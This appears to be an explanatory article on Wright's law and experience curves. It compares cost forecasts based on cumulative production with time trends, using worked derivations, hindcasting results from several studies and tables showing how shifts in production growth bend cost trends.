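# Wright's law, input growth and bends in technology trends

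## Experience curves, time trends and bends

Wright's law is the observation that, for many products, the cost of making one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. It is named after Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who published a paper on the cost of airplanes in 1936. Later researchers found the same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, speciality chemicals and semiconductors, and people now use it to forecast what a technology will cost after much more of it has been made.

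Many of the same products also follow a simpler rule, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two rules are easy to confuse because when production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. If production's growth rate changes, the yearly trend can steepen or flatten even though each doubling still cuts cost by the same percentage. Determining whether this has happened in a particular case, such as solar modules or AI, requires a few definitions.

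### What Wright measured

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an aircraft maker. He began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis on the literature that followed. Wright plotted the cost of an airplane, and separately the components of that cost, against the airplane's production sequence number. The curves dropped steeply and then flattened out on ordinary graph paper, but looked straight on logarithmic paper. The figure usually associated with Wright is a 20% fall in labour per airplane with each doubling of the number of airplanes. Materials and overhead also became cheaper with quantity.

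Wright had very little data. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. Yet Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, so at least the last two changes must have been projections.

Accounts differ on which labour figure Wright meant. According to Mishina, he estimated the cost of the Nth airplane. Colasuonno says his claim was about the cumulative average, meaning the average over every airplane built so far, and so does *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a cost-estimating guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In the guide's example, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, and the average falls 10% per doubling, so the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. The first 10 therefore cost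 $1,000 together and the first 20 cost $1,800, which means the second 10 cost $80 each on average. By the same calculation, the next 20 cost $72 each. The newest units are always cheaper than the cumulative average, but they also get 10% cheaper from one doubling to the next, so over a long run the choice of measure affects the height of the line much more than its slope.

Wright gave several explanations for the fall in cost. Workers became more proficient and were disrupted by fewer design changes, set-up time was spread over more airplanes, and better tooling let the factory use less skilled labour. Some of this is learning, and some is the benefit of a long production run. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, remarks that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Many later writers did call it that. "Experience" is the usual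 word for cumulative production, which is all the units made up to a given date. It is best read as a label for that quantity, not as a claim about why costs fall.

### The experience curve

In modern notation the relation is

C = A·Z^(−b)

where C is the unit cost, Z is cumulative production, A is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number, the experience exponent. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reserves "experience curve" for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows this formula. Most people use the two names interchangeably.

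The exponent gives the percentage fall in cost for each 1% rise in cumulative production. Few people think in those terms, so it helps to convert. Doubling Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), a number that *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that follow experience curves, calls the progress ratio. The learning rate is what remains:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.32, the progress ratio is 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, and the learning rate is about 20%. Conversely, b = −log₂(1 − learning rate), so a 10% learning rate gives an exponent of about 0.15 and a 30% rate gives about 0.51. An exponent of 1 would mean that cost halves with every doubling. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero, since their costs show no significant long-run decline.

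Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by the same percentage. Going from 100 units to 200 therefore brings the same percentage saving as going from one million to two million, although the second step takes 10,000 times as many units. At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings cut cost by 89% but require about a thousand times the original cumulative output. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

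Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line:

ln C = ln A − b·ln Z

With both axes logarithmic, the experience curve is a straight line with slope −b, which is why Wright's curves straightened out on logarithmic paper. A steeper line means a higher learning rate.

Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined how straight the line should be for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Colasuonno reports one of his arguments: if total cost is a sum of components, and the total follows a straight line, then every component must have the same slope. Suppose a product starts with $50 of labour that gets 20% cheaper per doubling and $50 of materials that get 5% cheaper. The first doubling cuts the total by 12.5%. The eleventh cuts it by only about 7%, because labour is by then a small part of the total. The measured learning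 rate falls even though each component keeps getting cheaper at the same rate. A constant learning rate is therefore an approximation, and it may be a poor one over many doublings.

### The time trend

The other rule leaves production out altogether:

C = B·e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the cost at the starting date, and m is the rate of decline. Cost falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−m) each year, which is close to m when m is small. For example, if m = 0.105, cost falls by 10% a year and halves roughly every six and a half years.

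This formula generalises Moore's law, which was originally about the number of components on a chip, not their cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, projected that this number would go on doubling every 12 months and reach 65,000 by 1975, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on integrated circuits. Smaller transistors also make each unit of computation cheaper, so the law extends naturally to costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that researchers then found exponential improvement in other computer hardware, including hard drives, whose performance depends on physics unrelated to transistor density. Researchers later found it in products outside computing too, usually at much slower rates.

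Rates of cost change differ widely. Farmer and Lafond report that solar modules have fallen in cost by about 10% a year since 1980, while the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend.

Taking logarithms gives ln C = ln B − m·t, so plotting ln C against time gives a straight line with slope −m. Wright's law gives a straight line when cost and cumulative output are both on logarithmic axes, so a product's costs can form a straight line on one plot and a curve on the other. For example, the costs of the factory with constant yearly output may follow Wright's law exactly, but they fall more and more slowly over time because each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last.

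### Bends and level jumps

A bend is a lasting change in the yearly rate of improvement, which appears as a change in slope on a plot of log cost against time. A level jump is a one-time gain after which the old rate resumes, so the line drops and then continues parallel to its former course. The made-up series below show one of each. Both start at 100 and fall 10% a year for three years. In the first, the yearly fall then becomes 20% for good. In the second, year 4 brings one extra cut of 30% on top of the usual decline.

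| Year | Cost with a bend | Fall on year before | Cost with a level jump | Fall on year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 90 | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 10% | 81 | 10% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 10% | 72.9 | 10% |
| 4 | 58.3 | 20% | 45.9 | 37% |
| 5 | 46.7 | 20% | 41.3 | 10% |
| 6 | 37.3 | 20% | 37.2 | 10% |

By year 6 the two products cost practically the same, and anyone who compared only years 3 and 6 would conclude that both had been improving at 20% a year. But their forecasts for year 10 differ widely, at about 15 for the first product and 24 for the second. In year 4, with only one unusual data point, nobody could tell which of the two paths a product was on.

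Moore's own trend did bend. In a speech to engineers, Moore (1975) predicted that the growth in components per chip would "change slope", from doubling every year to doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He expected this because part of the past gain had come from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which he thought could contribute at most another factor of four. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the doubling time did lengthen from one year to two, with an 18-month phase in between. Our World in Data puts the average doubling time at roughly two years over more than half a century.

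The Computer History Museum notes that the newer data behind Moore's revision included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips. Some of the slowdown he saw may therefore have come from a change in the mix of chips he counted.

Farmer and Lafond found several clear examples of similar bends in their cost records for 53 technologies, but the bends were too few and too small to make forecasting hopeless.

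### Input growth and returns

On the experience-curve view, a real bend could come from a change in input growth, returns or both. Input growth is the yearly growth rate of whatever drives the improvement, which is cumulative production for Wright's law and might be research effort, spending or computing power in other settings. Returns, which the learning rate measures, are the improvement from a given proportional increase in input, such as the cost reduction from one doubling.

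The two multiply. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then Wright's law implies a steady yearly decline in cost at the rate

m = b·g

an identity that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, trace back to work by Sahal in 1979. (Both g and m are logarithmic rates here, so a doubling every year is g = 0.69.) It also explains how both laws can hold for one product at once, and it is the reason that they forecast costs about equally well, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found.

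If a product has b = 0.32 and its cumulative production doubles every two years, each doubling cuts cost by 20%, so cost falls by about 10.5% a year. Suppose the trend then bends and cost starts falling by 20% a year. Input growth may have changed, with cumulative production now doubling every year and each doubling still cutting cost by 20%. Or returns may have changed, with cumulative production still doubling every two years but each doubling now cutting cost by 36%. Plotted against time, cost follows the same path in both cases. On a log-log plot of cost against cumulative production, the yearly points move further apart along the same straight line in the first case, while the line becomes steeper in the second.

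A bend that comes from faster input growth lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying the extra input, whereas one that comes from higher returns would continue even at the old pace of production.

Wright's law may also be an incomplete account of a product's improvement. Lafond and colleagues list economies of scale, input prices and research among the influences that a simple experience curve leaves out. There may also be an exogenous trend, meaning improvement over time that would occur even if experience with the product did not grow. A change in any of these could bend the time trend, and a careless analyst would attribute the bend to production.

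### Cost and price

Unit cost is what the producer spends to make one unit. Price is what the buyer pays, and it includes the producer's margin. Often only price records are available, so researchers use them in place of costs. Farmer and Lafond use "cost" for either, and the data that Nagy and colleagues studied for 62 technologies include both.

Mishina's bomber study shows that a product's price can fall much less than the labour needed to make it. In September 1941 Boeing's main plant in Seattle needed 142,837 hours of direct labour for each B-17 airframe. By August 1944 it needed 15,316, a fall of 89%. A simple experience curve fitted to the monthly figures has an exponent of 0.472, or 27.9% fewer hours per doubling. Over the whole production run, the price the government paid per airplane fell only 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. Materials made up most of an airplane's total cost, so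 the saving in labour lowered the total by a smaller percentage, and the last B-17s were also much improved machines.

Prices can also fall when production costs do not. If a product costs $80 to make and sells for $100, and new competitors force the price down to $85, buyers see a 15% drop although production has not become any cheaper. A drop like this within one year looks like a level jump, while margins that shrink gradually over several years can look like a bend until there is no margin left. Inflation also distorts the record, so researchers deflate their figures first. Changes in the product distort it too. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component once called a transistor.

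A bend in a time trend does not by itself show what changed. Suppose cost was falling by 10% a year and now falls by 20%. Production may be growing faster, or each doubling of cumulative production may cut cost by more than it used to. The cause may also lie outside the experience curve, in the price of materials, the seller's margin or the choice of what to count.

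## How well time and cumulative production forecast costs

A rule that fits past costs well can still forecast badly. Researchers test a rule's forecasts by hindcasting. They choose a past year, fit the rule to the data up to that year, forecast the years that follow and compare the forecasts with the recorded costs. In the largest tests, forecasts from cumulative production did only slightly better than forecasts from time alone, mainly because production in these records grew so steadily that the two kinds of forecast were nearly the same.

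### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each series covered 10 to 39 consecutive years and used the same kind of unit throughout. They included every series they could find that met these conditions, so the collection is large but not a random sample.

They fitted six laws to the logarithm of cost. Some use one explanatory variable and some use two.

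| Law | Cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Moore (the time trend) | Time | Close to Wright's law, somewhat worse at long horizons |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright's law |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production, and cumulative production up to the previous year | Worse at long horizons |
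| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large and inconsistent errors |

Under Goddard's law, costs fall because of economies of scale. They depend on how much the industry makes this year, so they would go back up if output halved. Under Wright's law they would not, because costs depend on cumulative production, which never shrinks.

For each starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to all the earlier data and forecast every later year in the series. They scored a forecast by the difference between the logarithm of the actual cost and the logarithm of the forecast. Errors were larger at longer horizons, and the square root of the error's size turned out to grow roughly in a straight line:

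r = α + β·h

where h is the number of years ahead and r is the square root of the size of the log error. The intercept α was between 0.16 and 0.19 for the five laws they kept in the comparison, and the slope β was between 0.024 and 0.028.

Nagy and colleagues summarise this as an error growing by about 2.5% a year, but that figure refers to r, the square root of the logarithmic error. With α = 0.17 and β = 0.025, r is 0.42 ten years ahead, and its square is about 0.18. The logarithms are to base 10, so the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 at five years and 2.8 at twenty.

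The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Goddard's law had a significantly higher intercept than the others, and errors grew significantly faster for the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen than for either version of Wright's law. The time trend was worse than Wright's law, with borderline significance. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, but this is not very impressive for a technology like sodium, whose cost falls by only about 1% a year.

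Goddard's law, which predicts costs from annual production, forecast poorly at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of learning on top of economies of scale, reasoning that cumulative production must contain information that annual production lacks. But the time trend, which uses no production data, also forecast costs better than Goddard's law at short horizons. Annual production fluctuates from year to year, and that noise alone could make short-term forecasts worse. Only Goddard's law implies that costs should rise when output falls, so an industry whose output fell sharply would be a better test, but the database contains few such cases.

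The laws with two variables forecast badly because they overfit, and Nordhaus's law is the clearest example. Suppose cumulative production grows at a rate of 0.30 a year and cost falls at 0.12. The fall could come entirely from production, with an experience exponent of 0.4, or entirely from time. Or time could raise cost at 0.18 a year while production, with an exponent of 1, lowers it at 0.30. All three versions fit the past equally well. If production growth then slowed to 0.10, cost would fall at 0.04 a year in the first version, fall at 0.12 in the second and rise at 0.08 in the third. With noisy data, small random errors determine which version fits best. Nordhaus's law therefore fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their error model.

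### Sahal's identity

The near tie between Wright's law and the time trend follows from some simple algebra. Suppose cumulative production and cost both change exponentially:

Z = Z₀·e^(gt) and C = B·e^(−mt)

Solving the production formula for time gives

t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g

and putting this into the cost formula gives

C = B·e^(−(m/g)·ln(Z/Z₀)) = B·(Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with the exponent b = m/g, which rearranges the earlier m = b·g and is known as Sahal's identity. Whether g refers to annual or cumulative production matters little. If annual production has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, cumulative production is roughly annual production divided by g, so both grow at the same rate.

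The derivation does not require production to affect cost. If a product's cost fell exponentially at a rate of 0.10 a year for reasons unrelated to production, while its cumulative production grew exponentially at 0.30 a year, its costs would still follow a perfect experience curve with an exponent of 0.33.

One can test the identity on real data by measuring m and g separately and comparing their ratio with an exponent fitted directly to cost and cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues did this for all their technologies and found that the two numbers agreed closely. Lafond and colleagues repeated the test on 51 technologies with a different fitting method. Some of their estimates are below.

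| Technology | Rate of cost decline (m) | Growth of cumulative production (g) | m/g | Exponent fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Titanium sponge (raw titanium) | 0.099 | 0.241 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

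The match is very good for solar modules and poor for wind turbines and laser diodes, whose production was much more volatile. Volatility matters because the fitting method gives the most weight to years in which cumulative production grew fastest. If cost does not fall unusually fast in those years, the fitted exponent ends up below m/g. Had turbine costs fallen by the same percentage every year, regardless of production, the method would have returned an exponent of about 0.06, close to the actual 0.07. For solar modules it would have returned 0.32, against an actual 0.38, which suggests that module prices fell somewhat faster in years of faster growth. Both series are short and noisy, so this is weak evidence.

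Agreement between m/g and the fitted exponent confirms that cost and production both followed roughly exponential paths. It is not separate evidence for Wright's law, because the two values would also agree for a product whose cost depended only on time.

### Forecasts from six years of data

Lafond and colleagues also compared forecasts. Instead of relating the level of cost to the level of cumulative production, they related yearly changes in the two:

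change in ln C = −b·(change in ln Z) + noise

Fitting an experience curve to levels or to changes gives different forecasts after a shock. Suppose expensive materials push a product's cost 10% above its curve. A forecaster who uses levels expects the cost to return to the old curve, while one who uses changes expects the usual percentage declines from the new, higher cost. Lafond and colleagues preferred changes partly because, for about half their technologies, a standard check on the fit in levels indicated a risk of spurious regression, in which two unrelated series appear to be connected only because both have a trend.

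They estimated b from the five yearly changes in six consecutive years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the six-year window forward and repeated the process. For the Wright's law forecasts, they assumed that the forecaster knew the industry's future production. A real forecaster would not have this information, and the time trend does not need it.

Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law seemed to do a little better at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far ahead, and Lafond and colleagues put little emphasis on the difference.

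Their theory of forecast errors shows where an advantage could come from. For the time trend, the expected squared error h years ahead is

K²·(h + h²/n)

where K is the typical yearly deviation of cost from its average decline and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h inside the brackets represents new shocks, which add up over time. The h²/n represents the error in the estimated slope, which matters more and more as the forecaster extends the line. With n = 5, the two contribute equally at five years, but at twenty years the slope accounts for four-fifths of the total.

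For Wright's law, the formula becomes

σ²·(h + (h²/n)·g_f²/(g_p² + s²))

Here σ is the typical yearly deviation from the experience curve, g_p and g_f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and future, and s measures how much past growth varied from year to year. If growth never changes, s is zero, g_f equals g_p and the last fraction is 1, so the formula has the same form as the one for the time trend.

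If past growth varied, s makes the fraction smaller and the forecast better. Intuitively, the forecaster can then compare years of fast and slow growth to see how cost responds to production. With the full-sample estimates, and assuming that average growth continues, the fraction is about 0.85 for solar modules and 0.53 for wind turbines. This benefit depends on Wright's law holding for the product.

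The formulas also let Lafond and colleagues judge whether an error was unusually large for a given technology. A 20% error is less unusual for DRAM, whose price is very volatile, than for milk. After they scaled the errors to account for such differences and allowed for some persistence in the shocks, the spread of errors was compatible with their model.

### Why cumulative production is so smooth

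Annual production can vary a lot while cumulative production hardly deviates from its trend. Suppose an industry that has made 400 units so far would make another 150 in a good year and only 50 in a bad one. Output is three times as high in the good year, but cumulative production is only 22% higher (550 units instead of 450). With a 20% learning rate, that difference lowers cost by about 6%.

Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing. If production fluctuates randomly around a growth rate g, then

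s² ≈ s_q²·tanh(g/2)

where s_q is the volatility of production growth and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 when g is small. At a growth rate of 0.10, the fluctuations in cumulative growth are only about 22% as large as those in production growth. At 0.30 they are about 39% as large. Slow-growing industries have smoother records because each year's output is a smaller addition to the existing total. For primary aluminium, the volatility of production growth was 0.256 and that of cumulative production growth was 0.040.

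This makes it hard for Wright's law to outperform a time trend even when it is true. The cumulative production of solar modules grew at an average rate of 0.318 a year, with typical deviations of 0.133. With an exponent of 0.38, such a deviation should change the yearly price decline by about 0.05. But module prices typically deviated from their average decline by 0.153, mostly for other reasons. Taking production into account reduces the unexplained deviation only to 0.145, a small improvement that is hard to detect in 41 years of prices.

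Wright's law does not always outperform the time trend when production is more volatile. For titanium sponge, it left less yearly variation unexplained than the time trend did (0.075 against 0.099). For laser diodes, whose production was even more volatile, it left more (0.227 against 0.202).

Production records seldom begin with the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing production by assuming that output had previously grown at the same average rate as in the record. If output grows at 1% a year, this adds about a hundred years' worth of output at the start. Such a large initial total smooths later cumulative production and can produce strange exponents. The estimate for milk is 2.59, which implies that costs fall 83% with each doubling of cumulative production, but at milk's growth rate a doubling takes about a century. Lafond and colleagues tried slightly different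 ways of constructing cumulative production, and their overall results changed little.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also forecast production. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), a study of 120 mature technologies, gives some idea of how hard that is. Its point forecasts of adoption were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and from an early stage. An error of a factor of two in cumulative production is one doubling, so at a 20% learning rate it would put the cost forecast off by 20 to 25%. This is a meaningful error, but smaller than the typical ten-year error that Nagy and colleagues found.

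### Alberth's different result

By contrast, Alberth (2008) tried both cumulative capacity and time as the explanatory variable in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, and found forecasts from cumulative capacity "vastly superior".

*Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth 2007), an earlier version of the work, describes the data and the experience-curve forecasts in detail. It covers 12 technologies, including solar modules, DRAM, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted an experience curve to two data points, forecast the price after one to six further doublings of cumulative output, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This produced up to 130 forecasts for a single doubling, which typically took between two and six years. Only four technologies had enough data for six doublings.

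The average log error was close to zero, but in money terms the forecasts were too low on average. If one product costs twice its forecast and another costs half, the log errors cancel out, but actual costs average 1.25 times the forecasts. Individual forecasts also had larger errors than the average. For combined-cycle gas turbines, forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it, while the cost itself fell only from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour over the whole 16 years.

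The reason Alberth found such a large advantage for cumulative production is unclear. The sample was small, and Alberth chose technologies that were still growing, all of them at least somewhat successful. But at least seven of the 12 products also appear among the 51 that Lafond and colleagues studied, so the choice of products is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another difference is that Alberth measured horizons in doublings, whereas Lafond and colleagues used calendar years. Alberth also fitted each curve to all the data so far, which makes a time trend slow to adjust after growth changes, while a six-year window soon drops the older data. But Nagy and colleagues also fitted their laws to all the earlier data, and they found that the time trend did almost as well. The two later studies covered many more technologies, so a small advantage for Wright's law is the safer conclusion.

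### What steady growth cannot settle

We can learn little from that small advantage about what would happen if production growth changed. As long as growth is steady, Wright's law and the time trend give the same forecasts, so they will be about equally accurate whichever is closer to the truth. To distinguish between them, we need cases in which production growth sped up or slowed down substantially, rather than more technologies with steady growth.

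Nagy and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their example is solar production, which was then doubling roughly every three years. If it started doubling faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but not under the time trend. Their database did not contain enough departures from exponential growth to show which was right. They suspected that the time trend would do worse over longer periods, because other work had found that information technologies improved at an accelerating rate over many decades.

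However, Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee (2015), who found substantial improvements in technologies with little cumulative production. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and others in which costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. Cheaper products may also sell more, so a correlation between cost and production does not show which one causes the other.

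Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still describe the best forecasting method as an open question. They expect solar and wind power to provide a real test eventually, because deployment must slow before around 2036, when the two would supply all of the world's useful energy at current growth rates. For solar electricity in 2050, their median forecast is about $8 per megawatt-hour if the time trend continues and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower deployment. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts.

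## How a change in production growth bends a cost trend

The two laws give different solar forecasts for 2050 because only Wright's law accounts for a slowdown in deployment. If we assume that Wright's law holds without noise and that production causes costs to fall, we can calculate exactly how a slowdown or speed-up in production would change the cost trend. If part of a product's cost decline were an exogenous trend, only the rest would respond to production.

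### From production growth to the slope

An experience curve has no dates on it. Ferioli and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Learning in Times of Change*, argue that accounting for time makes such curves easier to understand and use. Doing so takes only one step. Start from the logarithmic form of Wright's law

ln C = ln A − b·ln Z

and differentiate both sides with respect to time:

(1/C)·dC/dt = −b·(1/Z)·dZ/dt

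The left side is the proportional rate at which cost changes. On the right, (1/Z)·dZ/dt is the growth rate of cumulative production. If we call that growth rate r, the rate of cost decline is

m = b·r

This resembles Sahal's identity but holds at every moment, whether or not growth is steady. When production growth changes, annual and cumulative production no longer grow at the same rate. From here on, r is therefore the growth rate of cumulative production (experience), and g is the growth rate of annual production.

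A product with a 20% learning rate has b = 0.322. If its experience grows 15% a year, then r = ln 1.15 = 0.140 and m = 0.045, so cost falls about 4.4% a year. If experience grows 45% a year, then r = 0.372 and m = 0.120, so cost falls about 11.3% a year. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20% in both cases, but doublings come every five years at 15% growth and every 1.9 years at 45%. On a plot of log cost against time, the line for 45% growth is about 2.7 times as steep.

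### Why the bend is gradual

Suppose the industry has made 1,000 units so far and currently makes 140 a year, and the growth rate of its annual production suddenly rises from 15% to 45%. On the first day of faster growth, it is still making 140 units a year and its total is still 1,000. Experience is growing no faster than the day before, so cost is falling no faster. The decline steepens only as annual production rises relative to the total made so far.

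To see how long this takes, write Q for annual production. Since Q is the rate at which Z increases, r = Q/Z. Differentiating this ratio gives

dr/dt = (1/Z)·dQ/dt − (Q/Z²)·dZ/dt

Production grows at rate g, so dQ/dt = g·Q, and dZ/dt is simply Q. Substituting these gives

dr/dt = g·r − r² = r(g − r)

If experience is growing more slowly than production, r rises. If it is growing faster, r falls. Either way r moves towards g, which is why the two are equal after a long period of steady growth. For an industry that starts at r₀ and whose production then grows at a constant rate g, the solution is

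r(t) = g / (1 + (g/r₀ − 1)·e^(−gt))

In the example, r₀ is 0.140 and g is 0.372.

| Years after production growth rises to 45% | Growth of experience | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 23% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 31% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 37% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 41% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 43% | 10.9% |

The time r needs to cover half the distance from r₀ to g is

ln(1 + g/r₀)/g

which is about 3.5 years here. Covering 90% of the distance takes 8.7 years. Slow-growing industries take much longer. If production growth rose from 2% to 6% a year, half the change in r would take about 24 years.

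The slow start has a lasting effect on cost. Five years after the speed-up, cost is at 70% of its starting level. It would have been at 80% without the speed-up, and at 55% if the trend had bent all at once. The yearly decline eventually reaches 11.3%, but cost then stays about 37% above the path it would have followed after an instant bend.

A gradual bend is also hard to see in noisy data. In the first year or two of the example, the yearly decline steepens by only about one percentage point a year. The solar module prices that Lafond and colleagues studied typically deviated from their experience curve by 0.145 a year in logarithms. If shocks of that size accumulate for ten years, they typically move the log price by about 0.46 in either direction. The speed-up in the example lowers log cost by 0.44 over the same period, so it could easily be mistaken for noise. With shocks as small as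 those for wind turbines (0.050 a year), the effect of the speed-up would exceed the typical noise by the fifth year.

Even when a record clearly bends, its shape may not show whether the bend was sudden or gradual. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures of data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. Progress had sped up in all six, and they rejected a single exponential trend for each. But two straight lines joined at a break fitted about as well as a smooth acceleration, so they could not choose between the two. They did not look at production, so their results do not show whether faster production growth was responsible. If it was, and returns stayed constant, a century of continual acceleration would have required r to keep rising throughout.

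The bend has a somewhat different shape when growth slows. If production growth drops from 45% back to 15% after a long period at the higher rate, r covers half the distance to its new value in only 2.3 years but takes 10.6 years to cover 90%. This is because r changes at a rate of r(g − r), and r is largest when the slowdown begins. A slowdown therefore affects costs sooner than an equally large speed-up, but its last effects take longer to arrive.

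### When production stops growing

No industry can grow exponentially forever. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual pattern for a successful technology as an S-curve, in which production grows exponentially for a long time, often decades, and then levels off as the market fills up. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly too.

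In the simplest case, production grows at 45% a year for a long time and then stays at whatever level it has reached. With g = 0, the equation for r becomes dr/dt = −r², and its solution is

r(t) = r₀/(1 + r₀·t)

Cumulative production now grows in a straight line, by the same number of units every year, and cost follows

C(t) = C₀·(1 + r₀·t)^(−b)

where C₀ is the cost when growth stopped. The yearly fall in cost starts at 11.3%. It drops to 5.8% after 2.7 years, 2.5% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) likewise has the rate of cost decline going gradually to zero when production does not grow.

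The yearly rate of cost decline approaches zero, but cost can still fall below any given level if the industry keeps producing for long enough. The time required grows quickly. While production was growing at 45% a year, cost halved every 5.8 years. After growth stops, the next halving takes about 20 years and the one after that about 176 years. Someone who saw only the yearly figures might conclude that the technology had reached a physical limit or that its engineers had run out of ideas, even though each doubling of cumulative production still cut cost by the same percentage.

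### When production suddenly halves

A change in production growth bends the cost trend gradually, but a change in the level of production bends it at once. Suppose output in the 45% industry halves overnight. Because r = Q/Z and Z has not changed, r halves too. Cost keeps falling, but the rate immediately slows from 11.3% to 5.8% a year, which puts a kink in the line on the logarithmic plot.

If output then stays at its new, lower level, r keeps falling as it did in the previous case, but from a lower starting point. If output resumes growing at 45% a year, r climbs back towards 0.372, closing half the gap in about three years. Cost then returns to its old yearly rate of decline, but cumulative production ends up at half of what it would otherwise have been, a loss of one doubling. With a 20% learning rate, cost therefore ends up 25% above its old path. This is equivalent to reaching each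 cost level about 1.9 years late.

Steep falls in output are rare in peacetime records, but some occurred during the Second World War. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give the example of the M-20, an armoured car made by Ford. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, fell dramatically by the following spring and never returned to its peak. The labour needed per car still kept falling, and it followed a roughly straight line when they plotted it against cumulative production on logarithmic axes. At the Boeing plant that Mishina studied, by contrast, productivity stopped improving when Boeing scaled down B-17 production.

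### When production jumps and then resumes its old growth

The opposite shock is a large, lasting increase in output, perhaps because a government places a big order and other buyers later take its place. Suppose that output in the earlier industry, where production grows 15% a year, suddenly becomes five times as large and then resumes growing at the same rate from the higher level.

On the day of the jump, r rises from 0.140 to 0.699, and cost goes from falling 4.4% a year to falling 20% a year. But production is still growing at 15% a year, far more slowly than experience, so r starts to fall immediately. Cost is falling at 10.8% a year after two years and 5.5% a year after ten, and the rate eventually returns to 4.4%.

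Cumulative production approaches five times what it would have been without the jump. Cost therefore approaches

5^(−0.322) ≈ 0.60

of its old path, which means it ends up about 40% lower. It gets there gradually, and is 20% below the old path after two years, 30% after five and 36% after ten. On a plot of log cost against time, the line steepens for several years and then settles down parallel to its former course. This is a level jump, but a slow one, and for the first few years it looks just like a bend.

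The table compares it with the industry in which production growth permanently rises from 15% to 45%. Cost starts at 100 in every column.

| Year | Production growth stays at 15% | Production growth rises to 45% | Production jumps fivefold, then grows 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 95 | 84 |
| 2 | 91 | 89 | 73 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| 10 | 64 | 41 | 41 |
| 20 | 41 | 13 | 25 |

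For most of the first decade, the temporary steepening looks more impressive than the permanent one. After ten years the two products cost almost the same, but the cost is falling at 10.9% a year in the permanent case and 5.5% in the temporary one. Production figures show the difference immediately, but it takes years to appear in cost figures.

### What a forecaster would miss

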